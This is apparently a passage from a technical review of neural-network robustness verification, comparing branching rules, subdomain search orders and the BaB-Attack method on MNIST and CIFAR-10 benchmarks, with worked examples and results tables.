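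The sign of a neuron's coefficient matters because the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin. If the coefficient is negative, raising the neuron's output lowers the margin, so the relaxation uses the upper edge, which is fixed by l and u. If it is positive, lowering the output lowers the margin, so the relaxation uses the lower line, whose slope α the verifier can optimise. Li, Song and Li argue that splits should target upper-edge errors because the optimiser can reduce lower-line errors by itself.

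The paper illustrates the score with two neurons of equal influence. The upper edges matter under this score only if both coefficients are negative, say −1.

| | Range | Input at the corner | Upper edge | Real output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | [−2, 18] | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Neuron B | [−4, 4] | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |

A rule that splits the widest range would choose A, while DRG-BaB chooses B, where the relaxation's error at the corner is twice as large.

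The example is a good argument against choosing by width, but not against BaBSR. If both neurons have zero bias, BaBSR's score is the largest gap over the range, which is 1.8 for A and 2.0 for B, so BaBSR also chooses B. If B's input at the corner were 3 instead of 0, its gap there would be only 0.5, so DRG-BaB would switch to A, while BaBSR would still choose B.

### Results against BaBSR and FSB

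Li, Song and Li ran all three rules inside α,β-CROWN on three CIFAR-10 networks and one MNIST network. Each cell gives the mean number of branches, with the median in brackets, and the mean time.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1), 9.8 s | 8 (0), 7.1 s | 6 (0), 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5), 25.2 s | 52,884 (4), 30.9 s | 19,768 (3), 19.6 s |
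| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52), 40.7 s | 48,757 (50), 29.4 s | 34,936 (32), 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0), 8.5 s | 996 (0), 9.6 s | 651 (0), 8.4 s |

On average, DRG-BaB needed fewer branches than BaBSR on Deep and Base, but more on Wide and ConvBig. On Wide, its median was slightly lower (4 branches instead of 5), but its mean was 58% higher because a few instances produced very large searches. DRG-BaB timed out on 4% of instances on both Wide and Base, while BaBSR timed out on 3% on Wide and 5% on Base.

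The means therefore depend heavily on a few hard instances. In a separate comparison with a variant of its own score, DRG-BaB averaged 227 branches on the Wide instances that both versions solved, compared with 52,884 on all Wide instances. Replacing a few instances could reverse the ranking on Wide or Base. The medians on Deep and ConvBig, by contrast, are zero or one branch, so most of those instances hardly test a branching rule.

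FSB has the lowest mean number of branches on all four networks and the lowest mean time on all but Deep. Li, Song and Li treat it as a reference point rather than a competitor because each of its decisions requires more computation. That is reasonable for comparing how well the rules use the same information. But total time matters to someone who wants to solve hard instances, and there FSB's better choices usually saved more time than the extra computation took. DRG-BaB has the lowest median time on all three CIFAR-10 networks (on Base, 3.6 seconds against 4.4 for FSB), so it looks best suited to instances that need few splits.

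### Which parts of the score matter

Li, Song and Li replaced the parts one at a time to see what each contributes. The table gives the mean number of branches, with medians in brackets.

| Version | CIFAR-10 Deep | CIFAR-10 Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 8 (0) | 52,884 (4) |
| Real gradients instead of relaxation coefficients | 310,939 (44) | 695,209 (984,787) |
| Gap at the centre of the box | 11 (0) | 79,847 (4) |
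| Relaxation's intercept instead of the gap at a point | 11,385 (0) | 96,097 (3) |

Using the real network's gradients raises the mean time from 7 seconds to 212 on Deep and from 31 to 398 on Wide. Li, Song and Li suggest that gradients fade or become noisy in deep networks. They also point out a more basic problem, which h illustrates. At x = −0.6, ReLU(x + 0.5) is inactive, so its real gradient and its score are both zero. But the upper edge is at 0.3 there, so the relaxation has a sizeable error that the gradient does not reflect. The coefficient A is −1 at every point, because it describes the relaxation and not the real network.

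The evidence for measuring the gap at a failed counterexample, rather than at some other input, is weaker. On Deep, measuring it at the centre of the box works almost as well as measuring it at the corner (11 branches against 8). On Wide, the corner saves about a third of the branches on average, but the medians are the same, and BaBSR needs fewer branches on average than any version in the table. Measuring the gap at some actual input seems to help a lot on Deep, where using the intercept, which doesn't correspond to any particular input, leads to more than 11,000 branches.

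The evidence for ignoring the lower-line errors is stronger. When Li, Song and Li counted both kinds of gap, the mean number of branches on instances that both versions solved rose from 9 to 976 on Deep, from 227 to 1,334 on Wide and from 578 to 43,855 on Base. Total verification time also rose on all three networks, though by much less on Deep (from 707 to 790 seconds) than on Base (from 2,939 to 9,965 seconds).

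### Testing the score on h

The network h = 0.6 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) is small enough to check every possible split. At the spurious corner x = −1, both neurons score zero, so the score gives no reason to prefer either split. ReLU(x) scores zero by definition because its coefficient is positive. ReLU(x + 0.5) has a coefficient of −1, but it also scores zero because its input is −0.5, the lower end of its range, where the upper edge meets the real ReLU.

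If we used a two-sided gap to choose the split, we would choose ReLU(x). At x = −1, its lower line is at −α and its real output is 0, so the gap is α. With α = 1, this gap accounts for the entire difference between the bound of −0.4 and the real margin of 0.6.

But splitting ReLU(x) doesn't help if the verifier keeps the neuron ranges that it computed at the start. These are the best lower bounds after each split:

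| ReLU to split | Inactive part | Active part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| ReLU(x + 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Splitting ReLU(x + 0.5) removes the upper edge, and the optimiser can then deal with ReLU(x) by setting α to 0 in the inactive part and 1 in the active part. Splitting ReLU(x) leaves the upper edge in place, so neither part improves on the original bound of −0.15. This fits Li, Song and Li's argument. The neuron that causes the error at the corner isn't necessarily the one to split, because the optimiser may be able to remove that error without a split.

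If the verifier recomputed the range of ReLU(x + 0.5) after splitting ReLU(x), either split would complete the proof. Verifiers often don't do this. The verifier in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* computes the ranges only once, so it can visit more subdomains in the same time. BaBSR's original verifier updates them after each split, but only in later layers, and the two ReLUs of h are in the same layer.

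Both older rules choose correctly here. BaBSR gives ReLU(x + 0.5) a score of 0.25 and ReLU(x) a score of zero, and both of FSB's scores select ReLU(x + 0.5) as the only candidate. DRG-BaB's score would also choose correctly at x = 0, where the linear program has its minimum, because the upper gap there is 0.25. It goes wrong at the corner, which is quick to compute but can lie where the upper edge has no error.

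This is unavoidable with a single input, since either corner puts every first-layer ReLU at one end of its range. With more inputs, a corner can leave a neuron in the interior of its range. For example, a neuron that receives x₁ − x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1], has the range [−2, 2], but at the corner (−1, −1) its input is 0, where the upper gap reaches its maximum of 1. An image network has thousands of inputs, and few of its neurons are likely to reach an end of their range at the same corner. Ties like the one in h may therefore be rare in practice, but h can't show how often they occur or how many extra splits they cause.

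## Choosing which subdomain to examine first

When branch and bound has several open subdomains, the verifier must choose which to examine next. This choice is separate from choosing which neuron to split, and it matters far more for false properties than for true ones.

If the way a verifier splits a subdomain depends only on that subdomain, the order of examination can change which subdomains it covers only when the property is false. The search then stops at the first counterexample, and the order determines how much work comes before it. When the property is true, the verifier must examine every part of any subdomain it fails to prove, so every order covers the same subdomains.

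A small tree shows the difference. A visit means computing one lower bound, and each split creates two parts.

| Subdomain | Lower bound | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | −1.0 | split into A and B |
| A | −0.6 | split into A1 and A2 |
| B | −0.8 | split into B1 and B2 |
| A1 | 0.1 | proven |
| A2 | −0.3 | split into two parts, both proven |
| B1 | −0.7 | split into two parts |
| B2 | −0.2 | split into two parts, both proven |

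If both parts of B1 also have positive bounds, the property is true and the proof takes 13 visits. Suppose instead that the first part of B1 yields a real counterexample.

| Order | Visits if the property is false | Visits if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first (level by level) | 10 | 13 |
| Depth-first, A before B | 10 | 13 |
| Lowest bound first | 6 | 13 |
| B1 last | 12 | 13 |

A real tree can have many thousands of subdomains, so the order may decide whether the verifier answers sat or runs out of time.

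The argument may not hold if the splitting rule uses information from other parts of the search, because the order can then change the tree itself. It also applies only to yes-or-no questions, not to a search for the exact minimum margin.

### One wrong label at a time

When checking a classifier, a verifier can choose what to examine first before it does any splitting. Like an attack, it can treat each wrong label as a separate subproblem and stop at the first counterexample. Guo, Wan and colleagues, in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), solve these subproblems in descending order of their estimated chance of having a counterexample.

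The estimate, which they call label affinity, comes from symbolic interval propagation. Let r be the correct label, l(r) the lowest score it can receive according to the intervals, and u(s) the highest score that a wrong label s can receive. Then

affinity(s) = u(s) − l(r) if u(s) ≥ l(r), and −∞ otherwise

In an example from the paper, the correct label's score lies in [1, 14], and three wrong labels have the ranges [4, 24], [−11, 0] and [−4, 8]. Their affinities are 23, −∞ and 7. The verifier skips the second label, which can never outscore the correct one, and starts with the first.

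The best order can depend on how much the pixels may change, so the simpler rule of starting with the runner-up on the original image may not always be best. For one image of a 7, the runner-up is 3. With a perturbation of 5 (presumably on a scale of 0 to 255), label 3 has the highest affinity, but with a perturbation of 7, label 9 has the highest and label 3 the third highest. With a perturbation of 3, the intervals exclude every wrong label, which already proves robustness.

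The difference l(r) − u(s) is a lower bound on the correct label's lead over s. Affinity is this bound with its sign reversed, so eager falsification starts with the label that has the most negative bound. The bound is looser than necessary because the two extreme scores may occur at different inputs. Subtracting the symbolic expressions before computing the range would reduce the affinities in the example from 23 and 7 to 12 and 2.

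Guo and colleagues added the method to four verifiers and tested them on 100 MNIST images. They report speed-ups of up to 218 times, but the largest ones have little to do with the order of the subproblems. In the 218-fold case, the verifier DeepZ alone took 2,362 seconds. The interval computation excluded every wrong label for all 100 images in about 11 seconds, so no subproblems were left to order. On another convolutional network, the method made DeepZ 27 times as fast at a perturbation of 1 and twice as fast at 15, but slightly slower at 25.

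The results for Neurify are more relevant, because Neurify already discards impossible labels. Guo and colleagues attribute its speed-up of up to 4.55 times entirely to the order. I would expect such a gain to be largest when many properties are false, but it was largest for small perturbations on convolutional networks, where most properties should be true. Guo and colleagues also modified Neurify to handle one label at a time, which may explain part of the gain.

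Ranking by the chance of failure also ignores how long each subproblem takes. Suppose label A has a 60% chance of giving a counterexample and takes 1,000 seconds to settle, while label B has a 40% chance and takes 100 seconds. If the chances are independent, starting with A takes 1,040 seconds on average and starting with B takes 700. Ranking by each chance divided by the expected time would correctly put B first in this example.

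### A score for every subdomain

ABONN, the verifier that Fukuda and colleagues built, applies the same idea throughout the branch-and-bound tree. Its successor Oliva (2025) comes from an overlapping group, Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Both tools split ReLUs and give each open subdomain the same score:

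score = λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min

Here depth is the number of splits that led to the subdomain, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the subdomain's lower bound, and p_min is the lowest bound in the tree. Since p and p_min are both negative, the second ratio lies between 0 and 1 and is highest for the most negative bound. The weight λ is 0.5 by default. A proven subdomain scores −∞, and one with a confirmed counterexample scores +∞.

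A very negative bound may mean that the real margin is negative too. Depth also matters, because every split removes some of the relaxation's error, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is more likely to reflect a real violation.

After each split, the higher of the two new scores replaces the parent's score, and the change passes up the tree. The greedy version of Oliva starts at the top and always moves to the child with the higher score. This leads it to the highest-scoring open subdomain in the whole tree, so it is an ordinary best-first search. On the small tree above, it finds the counterexample in six visits if K is large enough to make the depth term negligible.

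ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, to avoid relying too heavily on the score. At each step down the tree, it picks the part with the highest value of

score + c · √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of subdomains examined so far in the parent's branch, n is the number in the part's own branch, and c is 0.2 by default. The second term favors parts that the search has neglected. Despite the method's name, ABONN makes no random choices.

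On the small tree, again ignoring depth, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.40, so ABONN splits B first. B's score then falls to 0.35, the score of B1. Adding the second term gives totals of 0.56 for B and 0.66 for A, so ABONN moves to A. After one split there, it returns to B and finds the counterexample on the eighth visit. The detour adds two visits here, but it could save many if the score were wrong.

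Oliva's other version borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes many random choices at first and fewer later. Let d be the difference between the scores of two parts. With probability

exp(−d/T)

the search picks one of the two at random, and otherwise it picks the higher-scoring one. The "temperature" T starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% each round. For A and B, d is 0.1, so the search picks A, the lower-scoring part, with a probability of about 45% in the first round. After 300 rounds, the same difference would give a probability of about 6.5%.

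### Results on false and true properties

Both groups of experiments used two fully connected MNIST networks and three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The main baseline was a breadth-first search with the same bounding method and rule for splitting neurons. The table gives the number of problems solved, and the results for Oliva are from its greedy version.

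| Experiment | Problems | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | ABONN or Oliva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN, MNIST | 216 | 154 | 139 | 149 |
| ABONN, CIFAR-10 | 336 | 76 | 110 | 248 |
| Oliva, MNIST | 178 | 161 | 131 | 162 |
| Oliva, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 115 | 176 | 377 |

The annealing version of Oliva solved 152 problems on MNIST and 358 on CIFAR-10. NeuralSAT, another complete verifier, solved 153 and 190.

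If search order is the cause, nearly all the extra problems solved on CIFAR-10 should be false properties. The separate results for false and true properties mostly fit this explanation. For properties that both Oliva and the breadth-first search refuted, Zhang and colleagues report a median speed-up of about 2.5 times for the greedy version on the CIFAR-10 Base network, and about 3 times for Oliva on Deep. On true properties, Oliva took about as long as the baseline.

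Fukuda and colleagues give this breakdown for only two networks, and they plot running times rather than speed-up ratios. On the smaller MNIST network, ABONN's times on false properties varied less than the baseline's, while the two methods' times on true properties were almost the same. On CIFAR-10 Deep, ABONN was much faster on false properties, many of which the baseline couldn't refute within the time limit. It was also faster on true properties, which doesn't follow from the argument about order.

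Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the order helped the splitting rule select better neurons. But in their algorithm as written, the rule uses only the splits that define the current subdomain, so the order can't affect its choice. Either the actual rule uses information from elsewhere in the search, or the two programs differ in some other way. Any such difference could also account for part of the gain on false properties.

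The largest speed-ups come from a few problems. Oliva's maximum speed-up is 81 times, but the greedy version's median is 2.2 times over all networks and below 1.2 times on the two MNIST networks. On one MNIST problem, the greedy version took about 50 times as long as the baseline. ABONN's abstract gives a maximum speed-up of 24.7 times on CIFAR-10, while its results section mentions speed-ups of roughly 20 to 80 times.

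The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less informative than the one with breadth-first search, because α,β-CROWN relies on a graphics processor for much of its speed and may have run without one. Both papers describe a machine with an eight-core processor and 16 GB of memory, and neither mentions a graphics processor.

It is also unclear how many of these counterexamples a good opening attack would have found. Zhang and colleagues chose perturbation sizes for which the breadth-first search needed more than one subdomain, but they didn't exclude problems that PGD could solve. NeuralSAT ran a random attack first and still solved only 190 CIFAR-10 problems, so many of the counterexamples are probably not trivial to find. However, random attacks are weak when a network has thousands of inputs. Running PGD before every tool would have better tested how much the order of examining subdomains helps.

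### Does a very negative bound point to a counterexample?

The score assumes that it does, at least on average. To see when this fails, write the lower bound L on a subdomain as

L = m − e

where m is the smallest real margin and e is the error of the relaxation. A very negative L can come from a negative m or from a large e, and only the first means that there is a counterexample.

The running examples f and h show how misleading the bound can be. The first bounding pass gives −0.1 for the unsafe network f and −0.15 for the safe network h. The bound for f is exact, while the one for h is 0.25 too low. A search that chose between them by bound alone would start with the safe network.

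The same can happen inside a tree. If the relaxation on side A of the small tree were looser, so that A had a bound of −0.9 and A2 had one of −0.85, the lowest-bound-first search would finish A before splitting B and would need ten visits to reach the counterexample, the same as breadth-first search. In practice, splitting partly corrects this mistake because it usually raises the bounds, so a branch with a loose relaxation gradually loses its priority, though this may take many splits.

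Guo and colleagues tested their ranking by counting how often each position led to a real counterexample. The share mostly declined from the first position to the last, which supports using the bound to rank. But on one fully connected network with a perturbation of 3, the fourth label gave more counterexamples than the first, which they attribute to loose intervals.

The best available test of Oliva is to vary λ from 0 (only the bound counts) to 1 (only depth counts). Zhang and colleagues did this on 25 problems for the CIFAR-10 Wide network. The average speed-up over breadth-first search ranged from 3.39 to 4.69 and was highest at λ = 0.5, which they take as evidence that both the bound and depth help.

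I doubt that the experiment supports this. The Wide network has 6,244 ReLUs, so ten additional splits raise depth/K by only 0.0016. With λ = 0.5, being ten levels deeper helps a subdomain no more than lowering its bound by 0.16% of p_min would. Depth then does little more than break ties. If the program follows the published formula, moving λ from 0 to 0.5 should hardly change the order, so the differences between those settings may be noise.

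At λ = 1, the search ignores the size of the bound and always continues from the deepest open subdomain, which makes it a depth-first search. Its average speed-up was still at least 3.39 times. Much of Oliva's advantage may therefore come from going deep early, which breadth-first search can't do, rather than from reading the bounds correctly.

The annealing results support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues also tried slower cooling on the Wide network, lowering the temperature T by only 0.1% per round. After 500 rounds, T is still about 0.6, and a part that scores 0.1 lower than another still has a 42% chance of being chosen. This nearly random search was faster on average than the greedy one. The bound probably carries some information about where counterexamples are, but these experiments don't separate its contribution from the benefit of leaving breadth-first order. Adding a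 purely random order as a baseline would help separate the two.

Another advantage of randomness is that repeating a failed run can give a different result. Zhang and colleagues compared the annealing version with ABONN on 34 false properties. On several of the harder ones, ABONN failed but at least one of the repeated annealing runs succeeded. In one case, ABONN failed even when it continued past the 1,000-second limit. Several attempts get more total time than one, though, so the comparison isn't equal.

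### Breadth-first search on a graphics processor

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) is a verifier that deliberately uses the order that ABONN and Oliva try to improve on. It handles a different kind of perturbation, in which an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. If five pixels of an MNIST image may change, there are about 2.4 trillion possible sets of pixels.

FocusBranch describes each subdomain by a set of pixels S and a level l. If the attacker may change k pixels in total, at most k − l of them may lie outside S. When FocusBranch can't verify a subdomain, it either divides S into smaller overlapping sets or adds another pixel to S and raises l by one. Once S contains exactly k pixels and l equals k, FocusBranch can't split the subdomain further, so it uses a mixed-integer program to search for a counterexample.

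FocusBranch searches the subdomains breadth-first so that the graphics processor can compute many bounds together. Deng and colleagues say this greatly increases the number of subdomains processed per second but concede that it can delay finding counterexamples. The design causes this delay because only the mixed-integer programs at the deepest level can return a counterexample, and breadth-first search reaches that level last.

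Breadth-first order also has an advantage for true properties, which is another exception to the rule that order doesn't matter for a proof. The advantage arises because the subdomains don't form a simple tree. The subdomain for pixels 1 and 2, for example, can come from adding pixel 2 to {1} or pixel 1 to {2}. If FocusBranch proves either of the smaller sets safe, it can skip the pair. A breadth-first search examines both single pixels before any pair, whereas a depth-first search might split {1} and examine the pair before trying {2}.

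Batching also makes the number of batches a better measure of search time than the number of subdomains. If the processor can handle every open subdomain at once, the small tree from the start of this section takes four batches, one per level. The counterexample is on the fourth level, so no order can reach it in fewer. More than half of the trees in Oliva's benchmark had between 50 and 1,000 subdomains, and a processor that handles tens of thousands at a time could fit each level of such a tree into one batch. For these trees, the savings that ABONN and Oliva report on a CPU might largely disappear. Order matters again when the list of open subdomains is much longer than a batch, since the verifier must choose which ones to include.

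Deng and colleagues recommend running a separate attack first to make up for the delay. They ran σ-zero, an attack designed to change as few inputs as possible, on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test sets, and skipped every image for which they already knew a small enough adversarial change. The table shows the effect on one fully connected MNIST network with 100 correctly classified images.

| Pixels that may change | Images ruled out by known attacks | Images left to verify | Images proven robust |
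|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 28 | 72 | 70 |
| 5 | 43 | 57 | 52 |
| 6 | 54 | 46 | 29 |

With up to five pixels, at least 52 of the 57 remaining properties are true, so a better order could have found a counterexample for at most five images. A fast proof matters more here than a better order. With six pixels, 17 images remain undecided, and some may have counterexamples that σ-zero missed. To look for them, a verifier could keep its large batches but fill them with the most promising subdomains instead of the oldest. BaB-Attack develops this idea in its beam search for hard instances.

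## Branch and bound as an attack on hard instances

On a hard instance, strong attacks find no counterexample and a strong verifier runs out of time before it finds a proof. More PGD restarts rarely help, because every run follows gradients in the input space and can get stuck at the same local optima. An alternative is to search over the network's activation patterns, since there are finitely many and a program can search each one exactly.

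Early evidence suggested that systematic splitting can outperform gradient-based attacks. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) compares ReluVal, which splits the input region, with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based method, on 40 false ACAS Xu properties. ReluVal found 50% more adversarial inputs on average. The gradient attack depends on the inputs it starts from, while splitting covers the whole region.

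### From inputs to activation patterns

Because a linear program gives the exact lowest margin within each pattern, the slopes that mislead PGD no longer matter.

The five-input network whose margin is the largest of f(x₁), …, f(x₅) shows the difference. It has one ReLU per input (not counting those that compute the maximum), so there are 32 activation patterns. Within each pattern every f(xᵢ) is linear, and minimising the largest of them is a linear program. With all five ReLUs active, the minimum is −0.1, at the corner where every input is 1. In the other 31 patterns at least one ReLU is inactive, and the margin can't fall below 0.2. Solving all 32 small programs is certain to find the counterexample, while a PGD run from a random start finds it about one time in a thousand.

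Larger networks have far too many patterns to list. Some patterns may never occur, but *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points out that the maximum number that can occur still grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

In principle, a mixed-integer solver covers every pattern without listing them one by one. It minimises the margin under the same constraints that Agrify uses, running its own branch and bound on the binary variables and using linear programs for the bounds. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) explains that any solution is a genuine adversarial example, and that the network is robust if there is none.

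In practice the solver can take hours on a small network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, give three reasons. A general solver doesn't exploit the structure of a neural network, it can't use the near misses that PGD finds with little computation, and it runs mostly on CPUs. The second reason is slightly overstated, since solvers such as Gurobi accept a starting solution, but that alone doesn't guide the solver's choice of which patterns to try next. The paper's method, BaB-Attack, addresses all three problems.

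### Sampling linear regions

An earlier attack, from *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018), already searched one linear region at a time, but without bounds. It looks for the smallest change that alters an image's label. It picks a random point near the image, computes that point's activation pattern, and finds the nearest adversarial example with the same pattern. This last step is a convex quadratic program if distance is Euclidean, or a linear program if distance is the largest change to any pixel.

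Croce and Hein found that moving from the best region to its neighbours doesn't work, because the best point in a region usually lies where many of its faces meet, and the number of neighbours there grows exponentially. Their attack instead alternates between two kinds of random sampling. The first samples around several adversarial examples that are up to 1.5 times as far away as the best one, to escape from a poor area. The second samples close to the best one. With the published settings, the attack checks at most 1,531 regions per image.

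On two tiny MNIST networks, with 50 and 65 hidden neurons, Croce and Hein's attack found the optimal adversarial example for all 50 test images. It took about two seconds per image on one network and less than half a second on the other, while the exact mixed-integer program took more than 1,000 seconds. The Carlini-Wagner attack's examples were up to 45% further from the original image than the optimum. On 18 larger networks, Croce and Hein's attack had a better average than Carlini-Wagner on 16, by 1.3% to 9%.

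Random points tend to land in large regions, so a counterexample in a small region is easy to miss. The attack also has to solve a region's program to rule that region out, whereas a lower bound can rule out millions of patterns at once. Marabou's local search also searches over patterns, switching one ReLU's guessed state at a time. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) reports that this search can improve on the results of AutoAttack.

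### BaB-Attack's pool of near misses

BaB-Attack begins with PGD from output-diversified starts. If every run fails, it keeps the inputs with the lowest margins in a pool. Their activation patterns are useful because if nearly all of them have a certain ReLU active, a real counterexample may well have it active too. Running PGD again from these inputs didn't help, according to Zhang and colleagues, because PGD had already lowered their margins as far as it could.

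To measure this, BaB-Attack gives each ReLU an agreement score. If the pool holds M inputs and the ReLU is active for k of them, the score is

c = |k − M/2|/M + 0.5

This is the share of the pool on the majority's side. In a pool of ten, a majority of nine gives |9 − 5|/10 + 0.5 = 0.9, and a majority of six gives |6 − 5|/10 + 0.5 = 0.6. An even split gives the lowest possible score, 0.5. The pool includes only inputs with distinct activation patterns, because copies of one near miss would make the agreement look stronger than it is.

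The pool improves during the attack. New candidates come from PGD runs that α,β-CROWN starts while it computes bounds, and from the small mixed-integer programs described below. Jaeckle (2022), in *Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, also criticizes ordinary restarts for ignoring all previous failed runs. He trains a graph neural network to narrow the search, whereas BaB-Attack only counts activations.

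### Beam search

An ordinary verifier that always splits the subdomain with the worst bound builds a wide, shallow tree. A counterexample's full activation pattern lies at the bottom of the tree, so BaB-Attack uses a beam search to get there sooner:

1. Split each subdomain in the beam on D ReLUs, which gives 2ᴰ parts.
2. Compute a lower bound LB on the margin in every part, in one large batch on a graphics processor.
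3. Discard the parts with positive bounds.
4. Draw K of the remaining parts at random, without repetition, to form the next beam. The probability of drawing a part is proportional to exp(−T · LB).
5. Repeat from step 1, now D levels deeper.

In the experiments, D is 8, so each subdomain yields 256 parts, and K is as large as the processor's memory allows. Parts with more negative bounds are more likely to be drawn, but the preference is weak because T is only 0.1 by default.

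The bounds have little influence on the choice in the small search tree used earlier to compare search orders. Two levels down, its four parts have bounds of 0.1 (A1), −0.3 (A2), −0.7 (B1) and −0.2 (B2), and in the version with a false property the counterexample is in B1. BaB-Attack would discard A1 and pick A2, B1 or B2 first with probabilities of 33%, 34% and 33%. A higher T makes this search greedier, unlike a higher temperature in simulated annealing. With T = 10, B1 would come first 98% of the time. Bounds on real networks may be further apart, in which case they influence the choice more.

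If K is 2, B1 has a 68% chance of being in the next beam. Otherwise the search drops the only part with a counterexample and never returns to it, so the beam search is not complete in practice. Zhang and colleagues note that it could be complete if it kept the dropped parts and eventually returned to them. But each round keeps only one part in 256, and returning to all the others with negative bounds would take too much time and memory. A failed run of BaB-Attack therefore does not prove that there is no counterexample, and a verifier that uses it needs its own list of open subdomains.

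### Small programs and diving

Even in steps of eight, the beam search would take a long time to fix thousands of ReLUs. BaB-Attack therefore hands some of the most promising subdomains to a mixed-integer solver before the beam reaches the bottom of the search tree. The solver keeps the states that the beam has fixed and searches over the rest. Up to eight of these small mixed-integer programs run on the CPU while the GPU continues the beam search. Each has a time limit of 30 seconds to 6 minutes, depending on the network.

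These programs can still be too large, so BaB-Attack also uses diving, a standard technique in integer programming that fixes many variables at once without exploring the alternatives. It fixes every ReLU whose agreement score is at least a threshold C, in the state that ReLU has in most of the pool. With C = 0.9, the ReLU that has the same state in nine near misses is fixed, and the one that has the same state in six stays free. Diving makes the search faster but removes any guarantee, because the counterexample may have an activation pattern that diving excludes.

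### Searching near a near miss

The neighbourhood search works from the bottom of the tree upwards. It picks a promising near miss from the pool and fixes every ReLU in the state it has there. Then it frees the ReLUs whose states vary enough across the pool, meaning those where 1 − c is at least a second threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the ReLU with six matching states becomes free, since 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the one with nine stays fixed. The solver looks for the lowest margin among the remaining patterns. If the result isn't a counterexample, it joins the pool for another round.

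This can combine the successful parts of failed attacks. Suppose two PGD runs on the five-input network fail. In the first, only the fourth ReLU ends up inactive, and in the second, only the fifth. The first three ReLUs are active throughout the pool, while the other two vary. Freeing those two leaves four patterns, and the solver finds the counterexample in the one where all five ReLUs are active.

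A larger pool of near misses makes this quite reliable. A random start puts each ReLU on the wrong, inactive side with probability 3/4, and PGD never corrects it. If the search frees every ReLU on which at least one near miss differs, then with ten near misses from independent runs it fails only when some ReLU is inactive in all ten. It therefore succeeds with a probability of about 75%, whereas ten more PGD runs would succeed about 1% of the time. This network is unusually favourable because each input affects only one ReLU. In a real network, changing one input affects many ReLUs, and the states from two near misses may be incompatible.

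BaB-Attack can also dive too far. In the same example, if it instead fixed every ReLU on which nine of the ten agree, it would often fix one in the wrong state, and its chance of success would fall from 75% to 25%.

### The results of 2022

Zhang and colleagues took all 10,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and eight networks labeled A to H. For each correctly classified image, they ran AutoAttack and two versions of PGD with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the images for which every attack had failed. The images it left unresolved were the hard instances.

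They compared BaB-Attack with a mixed-integer attack in Gurobi on these instances. Both had an hour and eight processor cores per instance, and BaB-Attack also used a graphics processor. The mixed-integer attack received tight neuron ranges from α-CROWN, which makes it a much stronger baseline than the original 2019 version. The last two columns give the number of counterexamples found and the average time, excluding timeouts.

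| Network | Largest pixel change | Correctly classified | Proven | Falsified earlier | Hard | Mixed-integer attack | BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 0.3 | 97.94% | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| B (MNIST) | 0.3 | 96.33% | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| C (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 65.63% | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| D (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 68.73% | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
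| E (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 74.18% | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| F (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 63.14% | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |
| G (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 60.86% | 5,015 | 1,071 | 0 | – | – |
| H (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 27.07% | 2,243 | 463 | 1 | – | – |

The size of the gap depends heavily on how the network was trained. G and H were trained with a method designed to make proofs easy, and together they have one hard instance. On F, which had ordinary training, 19% of the correctly classified images are hard. For A to E, which had adversarial training, the share ranges from 0.5% to 12%.

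BaB-Attack was at least as successful as the mixed-integer attack on every network and was usually 9 to 18 times as fast. The average times cover different instances, because the attacks timed out on different ones. But across the first six rows, BaB-Attack found only 88 counterexamples for 3,200 hard instances, against 56 for the mixed-integer attack, and left more than 97% of the instances undecided. On B, its 32 counterexamples lowered the upper bound on the share of robust images from 73.6% to 73.3%.

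The table counts only counterexamples, but the mixed-integer solver can also prove instances safe and may have done so for some of these. That seems most likely on A, the smallest network, where both attacks falsified 20 instances and a later comparison uses only 20 of the 47.

Zhang and colleagues tried six more attacks on the same 3,200 instances. The Square attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image, did best, with seven counterexamples. A stronger setting of AutoAttack and a distributional attack found two each, and the other three found none. The comparison favours BaB-Attack in two ways. AutoAttack already includes the Square attack, so the hard instances are by definition ones that a weaker version of it had missed. The other attacks also ran for at most about 12 seconds on average. Still, 500 restarts of PGD had failed on all of these images, so a little more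 time probably would not have let the gradient attacks match BaB-Attack.

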